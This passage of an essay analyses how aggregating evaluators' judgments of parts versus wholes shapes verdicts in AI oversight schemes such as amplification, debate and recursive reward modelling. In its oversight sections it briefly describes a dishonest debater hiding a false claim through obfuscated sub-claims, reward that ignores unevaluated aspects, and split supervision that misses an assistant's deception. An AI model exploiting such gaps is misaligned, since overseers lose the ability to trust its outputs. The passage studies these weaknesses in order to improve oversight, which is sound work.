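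p > 2^(−1/k).

These thresholds (0.71 for two criteria, 0.97 for twenty) also appear in List's model of how often the verdicts conflict, and here they show that the direct verdict is wrong when they do. The premise-based procedure needs only p > 0.5, because the majority on each criterion is then almost certain to be right.

The effect also appears in small panels. When three evaluators judge twenty criteria and are right 90% of the time on each, they accept a faultless output 57% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 4% of the time in a direct vote. If the output has exactly one fault, the premise-based procedure still rejects it 98% of the time, either for that fault or for one that doesn't exist.

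*Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (Miyashita, 2021) extends the large-panel result to other connection rules. If errors are independent and p is above one half, the premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, whatever the rule. The direct vote does so only under an extra condition. In a 2017 version, *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, the condition is that a single evaluator is right about the conclusion more than half the time even in the case hardest for her.

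The direct vote does especially badly on this test under "and" rules. Suppose instead that advice is acceptable if it meets at least two of three criteria. An evaluator with p = 0.6 is then right about the whole at least 55% of the time, so a large panel reaches the right verdict by either procedure. Under the earlier rule, which requires advice to be accurate and either follow the woman's wishes or explain why it departs from them, p has to be above about 0.65 for the direct vote to do so.

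### Giving the direct verdict some weight

A developer can also choose a rule between the two procedures. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) studies a family of distance-based rules in which the judgment on the conclusion counts t times as much as the judgment on a premise. The rule is the premise-based procedure when t is 0 and becomes the conclusion-based procedure as t grows without limit.

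When an output meets two required criteria and the panel is large, a share p of the evaluators accept each part and a share p² accept the whole. The rule then accepts the output if

(2p − 1) + t(2p² − 1) > 0.

The first bracket is the margin in favour of each part, and the second is the margin in favour of the whole. The second margin is negative when p is below 0.71. With equal weights (t = 1), the condition becomes p + p² > 1, so p must exceed 0.618. Evaluators have to be more competent as the direct verdicts count for more. Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the direct verdicts little or no weight, except in small groups whose members are barely better than chance.

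They also asked how well an outsider could do if she knew p, knew how often the criteria hold, and used Bayes' rule to weigh every vote. No procedure can do better than this, but with eleven evaluators and criteria that hold 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure came very close. If the outsider has to guess p, guessing too high is much safer than guessing too low. When she overrates the evaluators, she follows the majority on each criterion, as the premise-based procedure does. Underrating them makes her fall back on her prior opinion.

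The analysis so far treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad. In the example with three evaluators, the premise-based procedure wrongly accepts 14.5% of all outputs and wrongly rejects another 14.5%, while the direct vote wrongly accepts 9.0% and wrongly rejects 17.6%. The premise-based procedure is therefore better only if a wrong rejection is at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. List makes the same point about tenure decisions, where a university protecting its reputation should prefer the direct vote and a junior academic should prefer the premise-based procedure.

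The relative severity of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections matters less with better evaluators and a larger panel. Hartmann and colleagues tried eleven evaluators who were right 70% of the time, on criteria that held 70% of the time. Results got steadily worse as the direct verdicts gained weight, even when a wrong acceptance counted twice as much as a wrong rejection. The direct vote still accepted fewer bad outputs, but it rejected too many good ones.

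### When errors are not independent

Miyashita points out that the premise-based procedure is lenient under an "and" rule however the judgments are correlated, so it never makes fewer wrong acceptances or more wrong rejections than a direct vote. The accuracy figures depend much more on the pattern of errors.

Suppose first that an evaluator's errors on the two criteria tend to occur together, perhaps because she either reads an answer carefully or skims it. If each evaluator is always right about both criteria or wrong about both, the two procedures always give the same verdict. The premise-based procedure's advantage on good outputs comes from evaluators who are right about one criterion and wrong about the other, because it can use their correct judgment.

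Hartmann and colleagues tested a different kind of dependence, in which the criteria tend to hold or fail together while the evaluators' errors stay independent. With seven evaluators, the correlation made little difference, though at p = 0.6 giving the direct verdicts some weight helped. This is reassuring about overlapping criteria, but it does not cover evaluators who tend to make the same errors.

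A false belief shared by many evaluators can make a direct vote more accurate than the premise-based procedure. Suppose the advice respects the woman's wishes but repeats a false claim about her condition that many people believe, so that each evaluator has only a 40% chance of noticing the error. Each evaluator then accepts accuracy and respect with probability 0.6 each, as if the advice were good. A panel of eleven wrongly accepts the advice 57% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 17% of the time in a direct vote. With 101 evaluators, the figures are 96% and 0.2%. The developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether the advice is good and the evaluators are mediocre, or the advice is wrong in a way that fools most people.

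List describes another case that favours the direct vote. The board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, and it is safe only if every component works. If a component is faulty, each expert may be more likely than not to sense that something is wrong, but unable to say which component is at fault. The experts then blame different components, and a majority clears each one.

The effect can be large. Suppose one of the twenty steps in a long answer contains a mistake. Each of eleven evaluators has a 60% chance of concluding that something is wrong, but only a 25% chance of blaming the right step. Those who detect a problem but miss the right step blame one of the others at random. The direct vote rejects the answer 75% of the time, while the premise-based procedure rejects it about 3% of the time. Adding evaluators makes the direct vote more accurate and the premise-based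 procedure less accurate. This calculation uses the same connection rule as the one for twenty criteria but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the evaluators here are good at judging the whole, while those in the other calculation are good at judging the parts.

List therefore advises finding out which questions evaluators answer correctly more than half the time, and voting on those. This is difficult because answers to a sub-question can depend on whether evaluators have read the rule, as in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. A developer who measures accuracy on isolated sub-questions may not get the same accuracy when evaluators know what their answers will decide.

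### Dividing the criteria among specialists

In the procedures discussed so far, every evaluator judges every criterion. The distributed premise-based procedure instead assigns each criterion to its own subgroup, which decides it by majority vote.

List (2005) argues in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that people who concentrate on one question may answer it better, but that fewer people then answer each question, so a majority vote corrects less individual error. He proves that there is always a level of specialist accuracy above which dividing the questions among specialists makes the group more accurate.

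In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives an example with twenty people and two questions. If everyone answers both questions with accuracy 0.6, the group is right on each 75.5% of the time. If the group splits, with ten people answering each question, and their accuracy rises to 0.7, the group is right on each 85.0% of the time. The chance of being right on both rises from 57% to 72%.

The next table shows how accurate specialists must be to make up for the smaller groups.

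| Accuracy without specialising | Two questions, 50 people | Three questions, 51 people | Four questions, 52 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.539 |
| 0.60 | 0.639 | 0.668 | 0.692 |
| 0.75 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.910 |

List concludes that a small improvement is usually enough. That is fair for the first row, but less so for the last, where specialists on four questions must cut their error rate from 25% to 9% to beat a large group of generalists who are already good.

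His comparison holds the number of people fixed, which suits a committee better than paid evaluation. Twenty people who each answer two questions give forty answers, while twenty specialists who each answer one give only twenty. A developer who pays by the answer could instead buy forty specialist answers, twenty on each question, so neither question would get fewer answers. Specialists would then be the better choice if they were at all more accurate, unless they charged more.

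The division has a drawback that List's model leaves out. Someone who reads the whole output may sense a fault without being able to locate it, and this cannot happen if nobody reads the whole. For example, an evaluator who checks only the medical facts will not notice that the advice as a whole steers the woman out of her home.

### When there may be no right answer

Accuracy is easy to define for an evaluator's judgment about the course of an eye disease, but harder to define for her judgment that a paragraph respects someone's wishes.

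List raises the problem with a historical case taken from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have a second chamber of parliament. Very roughly, it was split into three equal groups.

| | Is a stable regime desirable? | Would a second chamber stabilise it? | Create a second chamber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | no | yes | no |
| Moderates | yes | yes | yes |
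| Radicals | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The Assembly voted on the second chamber itself and rejected it. The deputies could be right or wrong about the chamber's effects. But as List notes, on some accounts there is no right answer to whether stability was desirable. If so, we can calculate how likely the majority was to be right about the effects, but not about the decision.

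Bovens and Rabinowicz warn against giving up on accuracy too quickly. People who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake, and they may argue from the group's own goals rather than their private interests. If such arguments can succeed, the group's decision can be right or wrong.

A developer can also create a right answer by asking evaluators to apply a written policy. An evaluator's accuracy is then her chance of reading the policy as its writers meant it, and the calculations apply again. However, they measure only how well the evaluators carry out the policy, not whether the policy is good. If the developer instead wants to know what people value, there may be no right answer. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, distinguishes the aim of reaching true judgments from the aim of using a fair procedure. A group with the first aim may give experts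 more say, whereas a group with the second will usually count everyone equally.

### Reasons that people can contest

Pettit defends the premise-based procedure because he thinks citizens must be able to challenge what a government does by challenging its reasons. This argument does not depend on accuracy. Dietrich explains that it belongs to a republican view of freedom, on which people are free only if the state cannot interfere in their lives arbitrarily. If the state has to act on reasons it has made public, citizens can hold it to them. A bare majority against something gives them no reasons to challenge, and List adds, on behalf of this view, that the majority may have acted on a passing mood.

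The original advice example shows the appeal of the premise-based procedure, which lets the developer announce that the advice is acceptable because it is accurate and respectful. The woman, or someone acting for her, can reply that the last paragraph ignores what she asked for. If the group agrees, the verdict changes. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the developer can announce only that two of three evaluators rejected the advice, so anyone who wants to defend the advice has to guess what they disliked.

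But the procedure may make public a set of reasons that no evaluator fully accepts. In the example with three criteria, the developer would announce that the advice is accurate, respectful and clear, although no evaluator believes all three and all of them reject the advice. A critic could fairly ask who endorses the verdict, even though the group accepts each reason.

### Agreement without agreed reasons

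The opposing view, which List calls the minimal liberal account, is that a group should decide what to do and leave each member's reasons private. In his example, a legislature's members all want to protect a natural habitat. Some value its beauty, others its rare species, others its religious meaning or the tourists it attracts. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but none has majority support. If the legislature voted on the reasons first, it would reject each one and leave the habitat unprotected, against the wishes of every member.

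On this view, people who agree on an action don't need to settle their reasons for it, and may be unable to. Settling them can also do harm. For example, an atheist who votes to protect the habitat may object to a law declaring that God created it. List draws here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that judges often do well to reach "incompletely theorized" agreements, which settle the case but not the deeper principle.

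Evaluators of AI outputs can be in the same position. Suppose three people agree that an assistant should not help a man write letters to his mother in his dead brother's name. One objects that lying is always wrong, another that the mother will find out and suffer more, and the third that the letters dishonour the dead. If the developer turns these objections into three criteria and has the evaluators vote on each, all three fail by two to one and the assistant helps him write the letters.

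Each view can apply to some questions and not others. List mentions John Rawls's position as a compromise, in which a group makes public only the reasons that people with different worldviews can share. In the advice example, evaluators might settle the medical facts together, since nobody's religion or philosophy is at stake, and vote directly on matters where their deeper commitments differ. List also notes that someone who wants public reasons may still prefer a direct vote on a factual question if the evaluators are better at judging the overall question than its parts.

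The two sides differ most over what people affected by a verdict are owed. Pettit's argument is strongest when the verdict binds someone who had no vote and may want to appeal, such as a user whose request the system will now refuse. The minimal liberal argument is strongest when the evaluators represent the people affected and already agree on what should happen.

### What people prefer when asked

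If legitimacy depends partly on what people will accept, experiments could help. There are few, and they bear on the question only indirectly.

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) studied groups that must judge conflicting arguments. In their opening example, ten jurors consider a witness who says they saw a suspect in a car park. Six jurors think it was too dark to recognise anyone, and four think the car park was well lit. The group can side with the six and dismiss the witness, or it can accept only conclusions that contradict no juror's view and remain undecided.

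Participants saw examples of votes with possible outcomes rather than the formal rules. The researchers varied the circumstances to test what might make people care more about the minority. These included whether the minority had one member or four, whether the decision would harm someone, and a warning that every member would share the blame for a mistake. People generally favoured siding with the majority, though not under all conditions. The study compared majority rule with a compromise that overrules nobody, so it provides little evidence about whether people would accept premise-based or conclusion-based procedures.

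Awad and colleagues also cite Bonnefon (2010), which found that people prefer the more cautious outcome when a decision would harm someone. If so, people may care less about the procedure than about its outcome. The direct vote is the more cautious procedure in a court that requires two findings for liability. On a platform that suspends users for any one of several offences, the premise-based procedure is more cautious, because a majority must agree on at least one offence before anyone is suspended.

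## Amplification and debate as premise-based procedures

A developer can choose between a derived and a direct verdict only if evaluators can give both. Researchers designed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling for tasks where evaluators may not be able to give both. In each scheme, someone still turns judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole.

### Amplification step by step

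Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human expert, H, who trains an AI model, X, with the help of copies of X. A question goes through four steps:

1. H writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. An independent copy of X answers the sub-question.
3. H reads the answer and writes another sub-question, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
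4. H answers the original question in the light of the sub-answers.

A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions and takes over most of her work. X then learns to predict the answers that H′ and the copies of X produce together. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions she could answer alone. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. If a question concerns a hundred-page document, H looks up small parts of it as needed, and neither she nor H′ ever reads all of it.

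Step 4 applies the connection rule, which nobody writes down. Christiano and colleagues say that the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers, and that combining them usually involves value judgments as well as facts. The derived verdict therefore reflects the values of whoever combines the sub-answers.

It can also reflect other people's values. In one of their examples, H compares two designs for a city's transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks. At the top level, she must decide how to weigh these against each other. But the question about cost leads to a further question about how to trade present costs against distant ones, which depends on how much people care about the future. Whoever answers that question sets part of the connection rule. If H receives only a total cost, she cannot tell that she would have weighed the future differently.

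The discursive dilemma could not arise if H were one person throughout, but that is unlikely in practice. Even on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. A short program played the part of H in those experiments. A developer using people instead would probably need many of them, and H′ would learn a mixture of their standards. The toy problems also have exact rules for combining the answers, so X's success on them is no evidence of how it would perform on questions of value.

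### The advice example, divided between two people

In the original advice example, if evaluator 2 judges accuracy and evaluator 3 judges respect, the advice passes even though both would reject it as a whole. If H picks two different evaluators at random and asks each about one criterion, the advice passes half the time. A single random evaluator judging the whole would accept it a third of the time.

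When evaluators are drawn from a large pool, one person judging the advice as a whole accepts it with probability P(a and b), where a means "finds it accurate" and b means "finds it respectful". Two people who take one question each let it pass with probability P(a) × P(b). Splitting the questions is more lenient when, as here, people who find the advice accurate are less likely than others to find it respectful. It is harsher when some people are stricter than others on both questions. If half the pool accepts everything and half rejects everything, one person accepts the advice 50% of the time and two people let it pass 25% of the time. Under an "and" rule, a majority vote on each criterion is never harsher than a majority vote on the whole, but List's distributed procedure with one person per criterion can be harsher than one person judging the whole.

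Splitting also makes the verdict depend partly on chance. In the earlier case, twenty evaluators each reject a different one of twenty criteria, so all twenty reject the output. If each evaluator instead gets one criterion at random, the output passes whenever nobody receives the criterion they would have rejected, which happens about 37% of the time.

Training can remove the element of chance, but the conflict remains. If X learns from all three evaluators and answers "yes" to each sub-question as often as they do, the advice passes with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. If X always gives the most common answer, it calls the advice accurate and respectful, so the advice always passes and the distributed procedure becomes an ordinary premise-based one. Christiano and colleagues treat the sub-questions as a by-product of training, so the finished model no longer needs them. Its users see what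 looks like a judgment of the advice as a whole, but the model learned it from verdicts derived from answers to the sub-questions.

More detailed sub-answers would help. If evaluator 3 reports that the advice respects the woman's wishes because she can ignore its recommendation of sheltered flats, H learns about the recommendation and can form her own view of it. The more detail the sub-answers include, the closer H comes to judging the advice directly. However, they cannot include everything, because H asked for help to avoid reading everything.

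### Debate and the point in dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has no useful reply, without listing everything that matters about the two places, and the judge decides who won. To win, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points.

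This keeps debates short, but the verdict may depend on only one sub-question. Suppose one debater defends the advice to the woman and a critic attacks it on either accuracy or respect. The judge rejects the advice if the attack succeeds, and assumes that it meets the criterion the critic didn't contest. If the debate changes nobody's mind, the result depends on who judges and what the critic knows.

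| Critic's attack | Judge | How often the advice passes |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion, without knowing the judge's views | One random evaluator | 2/3 |
| The criterion that this judge thinks the advice fails, if there is one | One random evaluator | 1/3 |
| Either criterion | Majority of all three | Always |

A skilled critic that knows the judge attacks respect in front of evaluator 2 and accuracy in front of evaluator 3, so each evaluator's verdict on that one point matches the verdict she would give on the advice as a whole. When the evaluators judge as a panel, the critic loses whichever point it attacks, because a majority rejects each objection. The panel therefore accepts the advice, as the premise-based procedure does, although two of its three members reject it.

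Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes among several judges as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear. Voting makes sense for errors that differ from judge to judge, but a developer who uses it must also decide whether the panel votes on the contested point or on the whole answer. There is little experimental evidence on this choice because, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes, earlier experiments used a single judge for each question. That study introduces several ways of using more than one.

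The connection rule is harder to find in a debate than in amplification. When a judgment depends on several considerations, Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise them and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly if the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. Here a debater proposes the connection rule, and the judge considers it only if the opponent objects. The debaters may also share a premise that the judge would reject, in which case neither raises it.

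In some debates, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem and the complete proposed answer along with the critic's argument. The judge rules directly on the answer with the critic's help, which is possible only when the judge can understand the whole answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can exploit the procedure by splitting an easy question into sub-claims that nobody can check. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so her opponent, Bob, can't point to the false claim. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It resembles the earlier example of a long answer with one wrong step, where most evaluators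 sensed a mistake but blamed different steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles to deal with this. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach one a person can judge. In the example, the estimator can express a little doubt about every range without knowing where the factor is, and a prover who doesn't know where it is cannot gain an advantage by picking a range.

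Their theorem assumes a fixed connection rule and a single source of human judgment, which gives one answer to each question. The correct overall verdict is defined as the result of applying the rule to those answers. So if the source is a majority vote of the three evaluators, the correct verdict is that the advice is acceptable. The theorem then gives assurance that debaters will learn this derived verdict, but not that the evaluators would endorse it.

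One of its conditions bears on this. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall verdict changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Flaws in a quarter of those studies would be enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an output that meets all k criteria of an "and" rule, ρ is k, because the errors may fall on a different criterion each time.

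They apply the condition to errors in the estimator's probabilities, but the same inequality covers disagreement among evaluators. If the evaluators use the same connection rule, and at most a fraction ε of them dissents from the majority on each sub-question, then at most a fraction ρε disagrees with the derived verdict. When ρε is below one half, the derived and direct verdicts must agree. In the advice example, ε is 1/3 and ρ is 2, so the bound is two thirds, and exactly two thirds of the evaluators disagree with the derived verdict. If an output passes twenty required criteria, the bound guarantees agreement between the two verdicts only if fewer than 2.5% of evaluators dissent on each criterion.

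The protocol rejects arguments that are not stable enough, even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this for fuzzy human judgments, arguing that we should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, but it covers the same class of stable problems, so this limit remains.

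### Recursive reward modelling and the assisted judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a scheme in which a person still evaluates the whole. To train an AI system to write fantasy novels, for instance, a developer would need someone to read and judge each novel. AI assistants make this easier by summarising the plot and character development, checking the grammar and assessing the flow of the prose. That person combines their reports into an overall evaluation, which the developer uses to train the system.

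The user does not write the connection rule down, so it can include exceptions that no formula lists. The user can also open the novel if a report seems odd. But the reports must cover every aspect that matters. If no assistant evaluates the ending, for example, the novelist's endings may become arbitrarily bad without lowering its reward.

Leike and colleagues expect the user to evaluate less as tasks get harder, and to leave more of the detail to assistants that have earned trust. The direct verdict may then depend on the parts alone. Suppose the assistants learned from all three evaluators and report that the advice is accurate and respectful, as a majority believes in each case. If evaluators 2 and 3 defer to these reports, they accept the advice, and the direct vote is unanimous. The record no longer shows the conflict because evaluators 2 and 3 have stopped using their own views of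 the parts.

Whether the evaluators should defer to an assistant is clearer for accuracy than for respect. An assistant may know much more than evaluator 3 about the woman's eye disease, but evaluator 2 might learn from its report on respect only that other people disagree with her. Leike and colleagues consider one system that serves one user and set aside how to combine different users' preferences.

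### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early large test of splitting. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels and other books, which averaged more than 100,000 words. They cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model summaries at individual steps. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, which, above the lowest level, consisted of other summaries.

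Reading a whole book took a person more than twelve hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. Together, these took more than fifty times as long as a single step.

The researchers tested whether good work at the individual steps produced a good summary of the whole book by having people judge the final summaries directly, which the method was meant to avoid. They had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, write a summary and rate the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Ratings of whole-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings at any of the individual steps.

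Some context was lost because the model saw only one passage at a time. When a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Even if every step went well, the final summary could miss a theme such as growing love or resentment, because the theme may show only in details too minor for each chapter's summary. Readers said that many summaries lacked the essence of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. The summaries often read like lists of events.

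These ratings do not show a discursive dilemma, because the people who judged the steps and the people who judged the whole were judging different texts, and no connection rule linked the two sets of ratings. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. They would have preferred people to judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, with the lower summaries only as an aid, but their models could not take in enough text. That version would have been closer to recursive reward modelling. The study does show that people can approve of the pieces, each judged on its own terms, even when the whole is poor.

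Training at the higher levels did not close the gap. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained at every level, and further training at every level made the largest model worse. The researchers could not fully explain this. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

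### Later work on splitting tasks

Recent systems let the model do more of the splitting and checking. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes a short list of weighted success criteria before handing a subtask to a copy of itself, so that it cannot fit the criteria to the result afterwards. This combines amplification with rubric grading. The paper also notes that a plain pass or fail for each subtask cannot reveal weak work inside a larger task that still succeeds.

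*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision among specialists in different fields without breaking the task into parts. It is for problems where no single expert can confirm an answer, but each specialist can rule some answers out. These exclusions are the training signal. The method avoids combining sub-answers, but it requires a known list of possible answers, which value judgments often lack.

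*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but none captured whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, so deception could be missed even if every sub-answer was correct.

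### When nobody can judge the whole

In the advice example, the conflict is visible because the table has a column for direct verdicts. If the evaluators had to judge a ten-thousand-page plan to care for everyone in a city who is losing their sight, that column would be empty. The developer would have only the derived verdict, with nothing in the records to contradict it.

For some tasks this does little harm. A long calculation is right if every step is right, so a person with reliable verdicts on the steps gains nothing from an opinion on the whole. The care plan is different, because people might approve every page and still object to the whole plan. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers a similar case where an AI system writes a statement on behalf of a thousand people, and suggests splitting the task of checking it. A checker can confirm that each opinion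 in the statement is real, but whether the statement represents the group fairly depends on all the opinions together.

If nobody can judge the whole question directly, the verdict derived from judgments of its parts arguably conflicts with nothing. This argument is reasonable if the evaluators' only role is to apply a policy to the parts. It is less convincing if the aim is to do what people would approve of, since they may later find that they disapprove of the result. City residents who can't judge a transit design from its documents can judge the trains after ten years, but that is too late to train the AI on their verdict.

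The developer could instead try to predict the direct verdict evaluators would give if they understood everything, but nobody ever observes the truth to check that prediction against. Christiano and colleagues make this objection to a rival method, which infers people's goals from their behaviour and would need the same kind of prediction.

The stability inequality partly solves the problem, because it requires only part verdicts. If several people answer each sub-question and very few dissent on any of them, the developer can infer that most would agree with the derived verdict. This inference assumes that they share the connection rule and would give the same part verdicts after understanding the whole, and either assumption may fail for questions of value.

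### Testing on smaller tasks

A more practical reply is to measure how often derived and direct verdicts conflict on tasks where people can still give both. Books are a good size for this, since reading one takes a person twelve hours, which is slow but feasible. If the two verdicts nearly always agree on such tasks, a developer has some reason to trust derived verdicts on larger ones. Frequent disagreement would also be important to discover, and the test takes only modest effort.

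The reply depends on the assumption that the rate of conflict on small tasks predicts the rate on large ones. This assumption can fail in the earlier model of independent judgments. Suppose three evaluators each accept each required criterion with probability 0.9. The derived and direct verdicts then conflict 4% of the time with two criteria, 23% with five, 47% with ten and 53% with twenty. With fifty criteria the rate falls to 24%, because both verdicts are then usually rejections. A developer who tested only two criteria would badly underestimate the conflict rate at twenty. One who extended the trend from two, five and ten would overestimate it at fifty. Measuring at several sizes is still better than measuring at one, especially if the developer also records how evaluators' judgments of different criteria are correlated.

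The connection rule would also have to stay the same. Someone who requires advice to one person to be respectful might give respect less weight in a plan for a city, where more lives depend on getting the facts right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes that people check the subtasks of hard, fuzzy tasks and pass the judgments up to the main task. It also discusses training on an easier substitute task, which assumes that success there reliably indicates success on the real task and that it carries over from training to use. Tests of derived verdicts need both assumptions too. The book models provide some evidence for the second, since training on the opening passages transferred well to the rest of the book. The deception experiment shows the danger of relying on the first. A developer who had tested the split only on reading comprehension would have seen it help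 and had no warning that it was useless for detecting deception.

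## How the choice of sub-questions changes the verdict

In the original advice example, the evaluators judged whether the advice is accurate (a) and whether it respects the woman's wishes (b). A developer could get the same information by replacing b with the question of whether a and b have the same answer (s). The answer to s is "yes" if the advice is good on both counts or bad on both. The answers to a and s together determine the answer to b. For instance, if the advice is accurate and the answers to a and b differ, the advice does not respect her wishes.

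| | Accurate (a)? | Respects her wishes (b)? | Same answer (s)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the developer asks about a and b, the majority says yes to both, and the derived verdict is to accept the advice. If the developer asks about a and s, the majority says that the advice is accurate but that the answers to a and b differ. This implies that the advice is disrespectful, so the derived verdict is to reject it. Asking about b and s also leads to rejection, but because the advice is judged inaccurate. The evaluators' opinions are the same in all three cases, yet each pair of questions makes the group adopt the complete view of a different evaluator. A direct vote rejects the advice whichever pair the developer uses.

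A question like s can arise naturally, though it looks contrived here. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, take their example from the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. The debate included motions to move the parliament, to move the government, and to keep the two in the same city. They imagine a committee of three with the opinions in the table. Both move if the committee votes on the parliament and the government, but only the parliament moves if it votes on the parliament and the same-city motion.

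Questions about fairness often have this form. Suppose two neighbours insult each other on a forum, and three evaluators must judge a moderation system's decision to leave both posts up. One agrees with the decision, another would leave up only the first post, and the third would leave up only the second. If they vote on each post separately, both stay up. If they vote instead on the first post and on whether the neighbours should get equal treatment, the first post stays up and the second is removed, because two of the three evaluators reject equal treatment.

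Someone who chooses the questions after learning the evaluators' opinions has considerable power over the verdict. Suppose each of three evaluators holds one of the four possible combinations of views on a and b, all equally likely. If the questions are always a and b, the group accepts the advice 25% of the time. Choosing among the three pairs of questions to suit the evaluators' opinions can raise that to 44% or lower it to 16%, the same rate as a direct vote on the advice.

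### Procedures that ignore the wording of the split

Cariani and colleagues call a procedure *translation invariant* if restating the questions in an equivalent form never changes what the group decides. Such a procedure must always adopt the complete answers of one evaluator. Suppose instead that the group arrives at a combination of answers that no evaluator gave, and that there is a second combination nobody gave. If the questions are restated so that these two combinations trade places and all the others stay where they are, the evaluators' answer sheets look the same as before, so the procedure must return the same result. But that result now stands for the second combination, so the restatement has changed the decision.

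The argument works only if there are at least two more possible combinations than evaluators, so a panel of three requires at least five. Two criteria give four combinations, which is too few, but three give eight and twenty give more than a million.

The group adopts one member's answers, and the choice of member can depend only on which evaluators gave identical answers. The most natural procedure of this kind is a plurality rule, which picks the most common answer sheet and ignores near agreement. With a rubric of twenty criteria, two evaluators who agree on everything would outvote nine others whose answers differ from one another on only one or two criteria. If all the answer sheets differ, the rule has to choose an evaluator by a fixed order, so it cannot treat evaluators equally. Cariani and colleagues also prove that every translation-invariant procedure except dictatorship can reward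 an evaluator for answering insincerely, so a group that uses one to prevent manipulation through the choice of questions is open to strategic voting.

Their solution is to leave the group undecided and return all the tied answer sheets. In the advice example, this returns all three evaluators' views and no verdict. The distance-based rules described earlier do not help, because the distance between two evaluators depends on which questions are asked. Evaluators 2 and 3 disagree on both questions when asked a and b, but only on a when asked a and s.

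### Whether some questions are more natural

Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, proves that the premise-based procedure always gives consistent answers if the premises are logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible. This condition does not settle which split is right, because the pair a and b meets it and so does the pair a and s. Dietrich leaves open how a group should determine its premises.

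A stricter test, which Cariani and colleagues attribute to Nehring, is whether the reasons that bear on one question also bear on the others. This test favours a and b in the advice example, because medical evidence bears on accuracy and the last paragraph bears on respect, but both bear on s. Evaluators would also answer s less reliably. If their judgments of a and b are independent and each is correct 60% of the time, they are right about s when they are right about both or wrong about both, which is 52% of the time.

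Neither test settles the case of the two neighbours. One evaluator may start from equal treatment as a basic principle and use it to decide what to do about the second post, while another may start from the posts. Without a correct answer, the developer cannot check which question people judge more reliably.

Cariani and colleagues compare this to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Under some definitions of closeness to the truth, which of two false theories is closer depends on the vocabulary used to state them. Some philosophers reply that nature supplies a privileged vocabulary. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect one for every decision, and they are unsure what a debate about the right framing would be about.

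A court takes its sub-questions from legal doctrine. A developer can likewise set the sub-questions when evaluators are applying its written policy. But if the developer wants to find out what people value, its choice of sub-questions partly determines the answer. Letting evaluators vote on the sub-questions doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still choose the candidates.

### Replacing and merging questions

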